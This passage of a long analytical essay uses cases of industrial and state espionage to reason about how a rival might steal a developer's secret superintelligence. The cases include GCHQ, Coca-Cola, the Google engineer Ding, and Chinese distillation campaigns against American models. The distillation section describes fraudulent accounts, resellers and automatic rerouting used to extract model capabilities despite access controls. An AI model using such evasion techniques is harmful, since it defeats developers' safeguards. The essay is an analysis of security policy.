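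Prime worked on intercepting foreign communications, while Ellis, Cocks and Williamson belonged to the branch that protected British ones. No public evidence connects him with their papers. But the government withheld the classified appendices to the official inquiry, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Security (Case of Geoffrey Prime, former member of Government Communications Headquarters)* lists the Prime Minister's file on the case as still closed. No theft of public-key cryptography is known, but one may have occurred.

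His case is also a reason for a developer to expect less protection from its rivals' ignorance. Prime had offered his services to the Soviets before he joined GCHQ, and they wanted whatever he could get. A rival that has never heard of a developer's secret superintelligence might still spy on the developer for its ordinary research and discover the system that way.

### Why Pepsi turned the documents down

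In May 2006 PepsiCo received a letter in an official Coca-Cola envelope. The writer called himself Dirk, claimed to be a senior Coca-Cola employee and offered to sell confidential information. Pepsi gave Coca-Cola a copy, and Coca-Cola called the FBI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ex-Employee of the Coca Cola Company and Co-Defendant Sentenced* (2007), Dirk was Ibrahim Dimson, a New Yorker who did not work for Coca-Cola. He was getting its documents from Joya Williams, an executive's assistant at the company's headquarters, through her friend Edmund Duhaney.

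At Atlanta airport, an undercover agent gave Dimson $30,000 in a Girl Scout cookie box for documents and a sample of an unreleased product. The agent later offered $1.5 million for everything else, and the FBI arrested all three on the day of the sale. Dimson was sentenced to five years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Stiff sentence given in Coca-Cola case* reported that Williams got eight years, more than the 63 to 78 months the sentencing guidelines recommended.

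Pepsi had not asked anyone to steal. Duhaney told the court that Williams had approached him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two plead guilty in Coca-Cola plot*. So an insider may attempt a theft even if the obvious buyer would refuse, because the insider has to guess what the buyer will do. A seller also needs only one willing buyer, and Dimson hinted that he could find one other than Pepsi.

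Pepsi had several reasons to refuse. Buying the documents would have been a crime, and the conspiracy charge carried a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Pepsi's managers could not have known whether Dirk was genuine or whether he might blackmail them later. Any employee who handled the documents could have exposed the purchase. By reporting the letter, Pepsi earned public thanks from Coca-Cola. Pepsi also has secrets of its own, so it benefits if companies in its industry do not buy stolen ones.

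Pepsi would also have gained little. *When to Rob a Bank* (Levitt and Dubner, 2015) argues that even Coca-Cola's formula is worth nothing to Pepsi. If Pepsi sold an identical drink, the two companies would have to compete on price until neither made much money. If it published the formula, cheap copies would lower the price of Coke, and some Pepsi drinkers would switch. In *Coca-Cola theft* (Vanek-Smith, 2006), industry consultant Tom Pirko said that such recipes were easy to work out and that the companies depended on their brands.

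Despite some of the headlines, the formula was not what Williams took. Seyfarth Shaw's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Sentence of Coca-Cola Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (2008) describes the stolen files as secret marketing materials. Advance notice of a rival's new drink could be worth something, since Pepsi might have prepared a competing product or changed its advertising. Suppose it was worth $20 million, and that Pepsi saw a 30% chance of exposure, which would cost it $100 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. At the FBI's price of $1.5 million, the expected cost of buying would have been

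$1.5 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $31.5 million

These figures are invented, but they show how refusing could have been profitable as well as honest. Nobody outside Pepsi knows which reason led the company to refuse.

### Why nobody can count the thefts

The public knows about the letter because Pepsi, to its credit, reported it and prosecutors took the case to trial. There would probably be no record of the attempt if Pepsi had thrown the letter away, and there might be none if it had quietly bought the documents.

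Successful thefts are easy to miss because the victim still has the original. Prime was not caught until five years after he left GCHQ, and only because police arrested him for sexual offences against children, as Declassified UK notes. Failed attempts can also go unreported, since a company may dismiss an employee quietly to avoid embarrassment and a government may not want to reveal how it caught a spy.

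These gaps could badly distort the 77% success rate in Kao and Tadepalli's espionage cases, which include 126 successes and 38 failures. If only 10% of successes but 50% of failures became public, the true totals would be 1,260 successes and 76 failures, a success rate of 94%. If the percentages were reversed, the totals would be 252 successes and 380 failures, a rate of 40%.

Estimating how many secrets attract a theft attempt is even harder, because it would require a list of all valuable secrets, including those nobody has tried to steal and those their owners still keep. Historians can discuss the GCHQ case only because GCHQ chose to publish it. Cases like these can refute the claim that every valuable secret gets stolen, if they really are what they seem, but a developer cannot use them to estimate its own risk.

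### From soft drinks to superintelligence

Rivals would probably rediscover an AI developer's secret methods faster than Diffie and Hellman rediscovered GCHQ's. When Diffie and Hellman began, there was hardly any public research on cryptography, and they still caught up within a few years. Today's AI companies study the same problems with similar tools and hire from the same universities. A rival that expects to make the same discovery soon has less to gain from stealing it. If a method gives its owner an advantage worth $2 billion a year, stealing it now is worth about $6 billion to a rival that expects to need three years to find it independently, but only about $1 billion to one that expects to need six months.

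That calculation holds only if the rival can wait without serious harm. Diffie and Hellman lost nothing by being a few years behind GCHQ, and did not know they were behind. A rival that feared the developer would gain a decisive advantage might consider six months too long to wait.

Ignorance would also protect a superintelligence less well than it protected public-key cryptography. Ellis's contemporaries thought his idea was impossible, so they did not look for it. But several AI companies are openly trying to build a superintelligence, so a rival would know what to look for even if it did not know that the developer had succeeded.

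Pepsi's reasons for refusing would be weaker still for a buyer offered stolen AI. If the prize were worth $50 billion and the other figures stayed the same, exposure would have to cost the buyer about $167 billion before refusing became the better choice. Few companies could lose that much. The threat of prison might still restrain a manager, who would take the personal risk while the company got most of the benefit. The argument about price competition would hold only for a company that wanted to sell the AI, because a company using it for its own research, or a state using it for its military, would not be competing for the same customers.

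Pepsi and Coca-Cola were also subject to the same courts, whereas a state has little to fear from another country's courts. A later case involving Coca-Cola suggests how much this can matter. Winston & Strawn's *Former Coca-Cola Scientist Charged Alongside Chinese Co-Conspirator* describes an indictment accusing an engineer named You of taking secrets about BPA-free packaging to benefit a Chinese company. According to the indictment, her partners offered her a share in a new business and help in winning a Chinese government award. These are only allegations, but they describe a foreign buyer who wanted the technology and offered to reward her instead of calling the FBI.

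An insider's offer to sell a secret superintelligence would hurt its developer more than Dirk's letter hurt Coca-Cola, even if the rival refused. Everyone already knew that Coca-Cola had confidential plans, so Pepsi learned little from the letter. The offer of a superintelligence would reveal that the system existed. The rival could report the insider to the police and still start looking for another way to get it.

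## Insiders and hired staff: the Google files and the suits between AI companies

At least one insider has already stolen AI secrets from a large developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while setting up a business in China. A court convicted him of theft in 2026, but prosecutors did not prove that he had stolen for the Chinese government, and the judge threw out those charges.

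### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He did this without hacking, by copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That article gives a total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, so the Justice Department's figure may cover only the more sensitive material.

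The files described Google's Tensor Processing Units (chips it designs for AI), its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. These trade secrets concerned the machines used to train and run models, not model weights or training methods, and would have been most useful to someone who could get such machines built.

In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In November 2023 he presented the company in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm (The Wire China, 2026). He had asked a former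 intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was away.

Google caught Ding because it heard about the presentation, and it locked him out of its network more than a year after he had started copying files. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Nobody has shown that Zhisuan built anything with them. Ding did get seed money from MiraclePlus, but he might have raised some of it because he had worked at Google. So he copied the secrets, but it is unclear whether anyone gained much from them.

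Google had not guarded the documents very closely. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The law requires an owner to take reasonable measures to keep a trade secret, so the lawyers argued that the documents didn't qualify, but the jury disagreed.

### Theft, and theft for a foreign state

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage in February 2025. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty of seven counts of each crime, one for every category of secret.

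The two offences differ in whom the thief means to benefit. Ordinary theft requires only that he take a secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, knowing or intending that the owner will be harmed. Economic espionage requires that he intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an entity close to one, such as a company it controls. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each espionage count up to 15 years and $5 million, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

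The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled earlier in the case that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. The thief need not have handed anything over either, so prosecutors had to prove only Ding's state of mind.

They had some evidence. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The Justice Department said he also intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

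But most of this evidence came from the autumn of 2023, and Ding had finished copying in April. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find he had planned to work with the Chinese government as early as May 2022, and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria objected that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

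The espionage charges might have failed even with better timing. When Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage on 20 August 2026, he found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge thought the evidence from late 2023 showed only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". The distinction is a fine one, since selling a government a useful supercomputer presumably benefits it too. The Justice Department is appealing.

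Ding is appealing the theft convictions, which stand for now. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced him on 1 September to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The theft counts alone carried a combined maximum of 70 years.

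Sentences that short may not deter an ambitious insider. As an invented example, suppose an engineer thinks a stolen design could make a start-up worth $20 million to him, and he would count a year in prison and a ruined career as a $3 million loss. If he expects a 50% chance of being caught, his expected loss is $1.5 million, so the theft is worthwhile to him if it has more than a 7.5% chance of making the start-up succeed. He would need little additional money or effort to steal the files because he already has access to them.

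### Sanctions on Ding's backers

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which lets the government punish foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The department did not have to prove to a jury that Ding had worked for China. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, blocks property that MiraclePlus's funds hold under American jurisdiction and bars Americans from investing significant amounts in the funds.

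Unlike a short prison sentence for a founder, the sanctions give investors a reason to ask where the founder's technology came from. But they came almost three years after Ding's presentation, too late to stop a rival from using stolen AI. Beijing called the sanctions egregious and denied that China's AI progress had anything to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

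The government had first used the same law in February 2026, against a Russian broker. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the broker as Matrix, which does business as Operation Zero, and says the case concerned trade secrets stolen from an American company. An insider who can sell to a broker does not have to approach a rival, as the Coca-Cola thieves did, and risk being reported.

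### Why a theft that helps a state may not be the state's idea

When the jury convicted Ding, an FBI official said he had stolen "on behalf of China's government". Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge's version fits the public evidence better. Ding seems to have wanted to be a rich founder, and China's policies made the country a promising place to try.

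China's government may still have contributed to the theft without ordering it. A state that subsidises AI and rewards engineers who return from abroad can make stolen knowledge more valuable to the people who have it. A developer of a secret superintelligence could therefore face theft attempts that a government encouraged without knowing about them. Threatening that government with retaliation might do little good, since it could not call off thieves it did not know about. Persuading it to stop rewarding them might do more.

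Other thefts had closer links to a state. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how Walter Liew, an engineer in California, supplied companies in the state-owned Pangang Group with DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. American prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had enlisted him and that his contracts were worth about $28 million. A court convicted Liew in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years. Prosecutors also pursued Pangang for over a decade, but they dropped the case without explanation in July 2026, a week into the trial, so the court never decided whether the company was guilty.

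The cases that reach court are also a biased sample. Ding advertised what he could do because he needed investors. An insider who passed files to an intelligence service would have no reason to publicize his abilities and might never be caught. The known cases could make AI theft look more like the work of ambitious individuals than it is. Ding's case is not evidence that state operations are rare, though it would be a mistake to treat every theft as one.

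### The engineers charged over files accessed in Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury charged three engineers in Silicon Valley, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the alleged theft involved files on processor security, cryptography and other technologies. All three were arrested on 19 February and appeared in court the same day. The law presumes them innocent unless they are proven guilty.

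According to the indictment, Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google's files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected this, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. The indictment alleges that she then signed a statement that she had shared nothing, and that she and her husband spent months photographing confidential documents on screens. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work computer. A device associated with her then accessed the photographs in Iran.

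If the allegations are true, Google caught the file transfer but could not stop the couple from photographing what they already had. Photographing a screen leaves no record on the company's network. It would be an impractical way to steal terabytes of model weights, but a few photographs could capture an important training method.

The press release's title mentions Iran, but the release lists no charge of economic espionage and names no recipient there. The defendants are charged with conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. They may have taken the files for a foreign government, or they may have wanted them for their own careers and opened them on a family visit, and the charges don't establish which.

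### xAI, OpenAI and the limits of lawful hiring

A rival company can also hire a developer's staff, whose tacit knowledge stays useful long after any stolen document is out of date. This is usually legal, which makes it hard to say when hiring becomes theft.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A temporary court order restricted the work he could do there. The next month, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets.

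Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had rewritten its complaint once but still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Chen (2026) notes in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* that the dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again.

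The ruling concerned what xAI could plausibly claim about OpenAI. It did not establish that Li took nothing, since an employee can steal files without the new employer's knowledge. Under American law, the new employer is liable if it acquires or uses a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, someone obtained improperly. Asking a recruit to bring files would plainly qualify, but a company can hire several people from the same competitor, even to catch up with it, without becoming liable.

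Courts also let workers take their general skills to a new job, but not an employer's particular secrets, even those they have memorised. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can restrict what someone does in a new job if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, but not merely because of what they know. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

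These rules work best when someone has copied files. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer knowing that one expensive line of research failed and another succeeded, and she recommends the second at her new company. She may be disclosing a trade secret, but her new colleagues may think she has good judgement, and her old employer will probably never find out. A company that wants to benefit from such knowledge also has a reason not to ask where it came from.

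A developer that keeps a superintelligence secret is at risk when rivals try to hire its staff, even if every recruit obeys the law. Rivals could make generous offers without knowing what the staff were working on, and notice who refused to discuss their last two years of work. The developer could pay people enough to stay, but unusually high pay might itself attract attention. If it isolated its researchers instead, rivals could no longer hire them lawfully and would have more reason to look for one willing to steal.

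### What East Germany gained from spying

Ding's case shows little about what a state can gain from stealing on a large scale. East Germany provides better evidence because its foreign intelligence service kept a database of the information its agents supplied. The service destroyed most of its files in 1990, but a copy of the database survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020), uses it to study the whole flow of information from East German informants between 1970 and 1989.

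Glitz and Meyersson matched the stolen information to industries and compared it with the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany. Total factor productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, so it roughly reflects technology and organisation. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information, as would be expected if espionage worked. The result held when they accounted for other ways technology might have reached the East.

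They estimated that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. This is a substantial benefit, although it did not bring East Germany close to the West. The estimate is uncertain because the spy service did not choose its targets at random. If it sent its best agents to industries that the government was already favouring with money and engineers, the estimate would include some of the gains from that support.

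A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The gains were also larger in industries already closer to West German technology, presumably because their engineers could make better use of what they received. Soviet physicists had likewise benefited from the atomic papers because they were already working on the bomb. An AI laboratory a few months behind the developer of a secret superintelligence would therefore probably gain more from a stolen training method than one several years behind.

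Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that espionage displaced some of East Germany's own research. An industry that expects to receive Western designs has less reason to develop its own, so it depends on further thefts and may lose the skills it needs to improve on what it copies. This would tend to keep a thief behind the leader, but it would matter less to a rival that stole an ASI's weights, because the ASI could do the rival's research.

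The East German gains can be reconciled with Kao and Tadepalli's failure to find that China's share of exports rose after thefts from American firms. An industry can become more productive without exporting more, and Kao and Tadepalli studied separate cases that mostly involved individual thieves, while East Germany ran a continuous programme for two decades. A single theft like Ding's may well gain a state nothing, but a government that collects thousands of secrets can benefit even if most of them are useless, so one disappointing theft would give it little reason to stop.

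## Copying through the product: the distillation campaigns against American models

If a developer sells access to its models, a rival can copy them without spies or recruits by distilling them, which means training its own model on their answers. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but some details of the accusation do not fit the dates, and it is unclear how much the companies gained. Closing the product to outsiders would end this kind of copying but give rivals more reason to spy.

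### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to improve a weaker "student". The rival writes questions about a skill it wants the student to improve, such as programming, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

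In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives every possible next word, perhaps 90% for one word and 8% for another. The Chinese companies could not have used this form, although SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) explains distillation this way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers do not show customers the information this method requires. A rival that sees only the chosen words learns less from each answer and needs more answers.

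Distillation helps most when the teacher model has a skill that the student model lacks. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert gives the example of advanced physics problems, where American models are far ahead. The student also picks up the teacher's habits, which is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, the American company Anthropic's model.

The student does not get the teacher's weights or the methods behind them, and it cannot learn everything by imitation. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival cannot buy them from another company. Producing these attempts takes most of the computing power, which the rival must supply itself. Imitation is also unreliable. Lambert notes that researchers have often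 seen a student get worse after training on a good teacher's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict.

The most useful output for a rival to collect is the teacher model's reasoning, the long working-out that precedes an answer. Several developers already hide this part of their product from users to protect the rest, and Lambert thinks Google probably began doing so because it feared distillation.

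### The companies' reports and the White House memo

OpenAI had suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models since early 2025, but the first detailed figures came from Anthropic a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

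| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, inoffensive replies on political subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and operating tools |

Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

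These campaigns probably cost very little. Lambert guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges would then total between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion would cost $4 million, or 0.4% of the $1 billion assumed earlier for a spying operation.

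That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. In April 2026 the White House issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), the memo conceded that the copies do not match the full performance of the originals and only appear comparable on certain tests, at a fraction of the cost.

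### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, using resellers to get round regional restrictions and hide their identities. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

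The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. In the documents Reuters reviewed, the government encourages distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models. As in Linwei Ding's case, the state may have made copying more rewarding without directing it.

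The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But at the same invented price, 50 billion tokens of answers would add only $500,000. The published figure leaves out a larger cost that DeepSeek did not have to pay, which is what American developers spent building the teacher models.

### Source models that came too late

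The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. The list includes three models that came out too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (February 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (end of September 2025). Sonnet 4.5 also did not exist in mid-2025, when the alleged distillation ended.

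The most likely explanation is careless drafting. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have counted them all as R1 and V3. That would explain most of the late entries but not the stated period. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem, because it includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about three weeks after M2, the MiniMax model it supposedly improved. It is also odd that a catalogue of malicious extraction lists GPT-oss-20b under Moonshot, since OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

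The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is also about timing. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, and the agencies repeated the claim in September. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model on it and release the result in two weeks. Lambert also thinks Fable probably made no difference to K3.

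Two weeks may be a slight underestimate, since Moonshot could also have collected some answers while Fable was on sale before the US government temporarily blocked it. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that collecting can begin within a day of a release. So Moonshot may well have questioned Fable and used some of its answers late in K3's training, as the government alleges, even if those answers aren't why K3 is so good. The agencies may have secret evidence that Moonshot collected the data, but they would need different evidence to show what the data contributed to K3.

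These errors do not show that the companies are innocent. Some Chinese researchers have said in their own papers that they distilled American models. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models.

### The Chinese replies

China's government denied the accusation and defended the practice. After Kratsios's statement, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the United States had no evidence and was ignoring the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The day after the September advisory appeared, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused American companies of imposing unfair terms on their users, and threatened countermeasures if Washington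 acted against Chinese companies (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Moonshot had not commented when SiliconANGLE reported Kratsios's accusation in July.

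Chinese officials were less absolute in private. According to an American official quoted by Reuters, they said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling. Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, and Thinking Machines had a legal way to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so the Chinese companies that used the same technique on those models did not have permission.

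### Whether it is theft

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called covert distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", while Reuters stated that distillation is not illegal. The two claims are partly about different things, since Heck meant campaigns that use false accounts and Reuters meant the technique itself.

The case against calling distillation theft is that the rival pays for answers the developer has chosen to sell. The developer still has its weights and methods, and a customer who breaks the terms of service has broken a contract, which is usually a matter for a civil suit. Developers have also enforced these terms inconsistently. Lambert recalls that American academics used to worry about breaking them, but that no company took action against the smaller model builders. Critics also found Anthropic's complaint ironic because the company had trained Claude on huge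 amounts of copyrighted writing.

The false accounts weaken the companies' legal position. American trade secret law allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) but forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. A developer could argue that the rival lied to get access, but it would still have to show that the model's answers revealed a secret. That is difficult for ordinary answers, which any customer can read, and easier for reasoning that the developer deliberately hid. Whatever a court decided, using false accounts to get round a ban counts as a theft attempt in the broad sense, unlike distilling an openly released model, because the company is seeking restricted capabilities without permission.

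The penalties have mostly been light. A developer that detects a campaign can close the accounts, but Anthropic found that new ones replaced them. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require the government to list the companies responsible and would allow the president to freeze their property. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that developers' own defences cannot change the companies' incentives, and that only government sanctions would penalise them enough to do so. Under the earlier rule, distillation can be worthwhile even if V is modest, because c and L are both low.

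### How much of the progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

The quantities suggest that distillation matters more to some companies than to others. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have had a negligible effect on a new model, but the Moonshot and MiniMax totals could have been useful. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at the corresponding stage of training, and 150 billion to 400 billion tokens would be roughly 8 to 20 times that. However, Anthropic could count only exchanges with its own models, and only those it detected.

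Lambert also argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. If copying answers were enough, he says, every laboratory could catch up with K3 by training on its answers, and they have not. This is a strong argument against the claim that distillation alone produced K3, but a weaker one against the claim that it saved Moonshot time, because a laboratory with good engineers and a good reinforcement learning system can do more with the same answers.

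K3's results support the same conclusion. *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*, by Coutures, Drew and Holmes, reports that K3 came top of a leading coding ranking, ahead of Fable 5. A student model can outperform its teacher, and Lambert believes one of Anthropic's smaller models once overtook the larger model that had helped to train it. But the student needs something besides the teacher's answers to surpass it.

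The public evidence does not support the phrase "critical core" for all six companies. Just Security's article favours sanctions but says the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. Distillation probably saved good laboratories some months of work on the skills they targeted. That still helps a company short of chips, because the developer's chips produce the answers. Lambert observes that getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

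### Closing the product to outsiders

A rival cannot distil a model until the developer releases it, because distillation requires querying the model. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models. If a developer had used a stronger model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival three to six months behind the public version would be seven to ten months behind the developer.

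Some developers already partly restrict access. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it carefully chose which of its most advanced capabilities to include in released models, partly to protect those capabilities from competitors (Fortune, 2025). Lambert suggests that a company could offer its most valuable models only inside its own products, but doubts that any leading laboratory would stop selling direct access, because too much of its business depends on those sales. A developer that kept a superintelligence secret would have to recover its cost some other way.

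Keeping outsiders away from a secret ASI might not prevent copying. Laboratories use unreleased models to produce training data for the ones they sell. If a developer did this with its ASI, a rival could gain some of the ASI's ability by distilling the public model. The developer would have to keep the ASI's answers out of its products' training data or accept that those products would help its competitors.

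Closing access also strengthens the case for spying. Take the earlier figures of $50 billion for a full copy and $1 billion for a spying operation, and suppose the rival could get $20 billion of that value by distilling the ASI at almost no cost. While the ASI is on sale, stealing the weights would add only $30 billion, so the operation pays if its chance of success is above 1/30, or 3.3%. If the developer closes access, the threshold falls to 1/50, or 2%. A rival with a 3% chance of success would therefore spy only if it could not distil.

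Closing the product can reduce the developer's expected loss even if it provokes a theft attempt. In this example, the rival is certain to get $20 billion of value if access stays open, but if access is closed it has only a 3% chance of getting $50 billion, for an expected value of $1.5 billion. But a developer that considers a stolen ASI catastrophic might prefer to let rivals have a partial copy rather than risk the theft of the whole system.

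When access to American models became harder but not impossible, rivals found other ways to query them. Chinese companies kept using Claude through resellers although Anthropic would not sell to them, and the NSA, CISA and FBI described systems that switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. This is not evidence that rivals moved from distillation to spying or hacking, and it could hardly be, because they could still distil. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a closer test of whether they would, because the company withheld it from the public.

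## A model withheld from the public: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company feared what criminals and hostile states would do with it. This is the nearest real case to a secret superintelligence, although the model was not superintelligent and was only partly secret. Anthropic described what it could do and gave dozens of organisations access to it, including its rivals Google and Microsoft, while keeping only the weights and the methods behind them hidden.

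### From a leaked draft to a public successor

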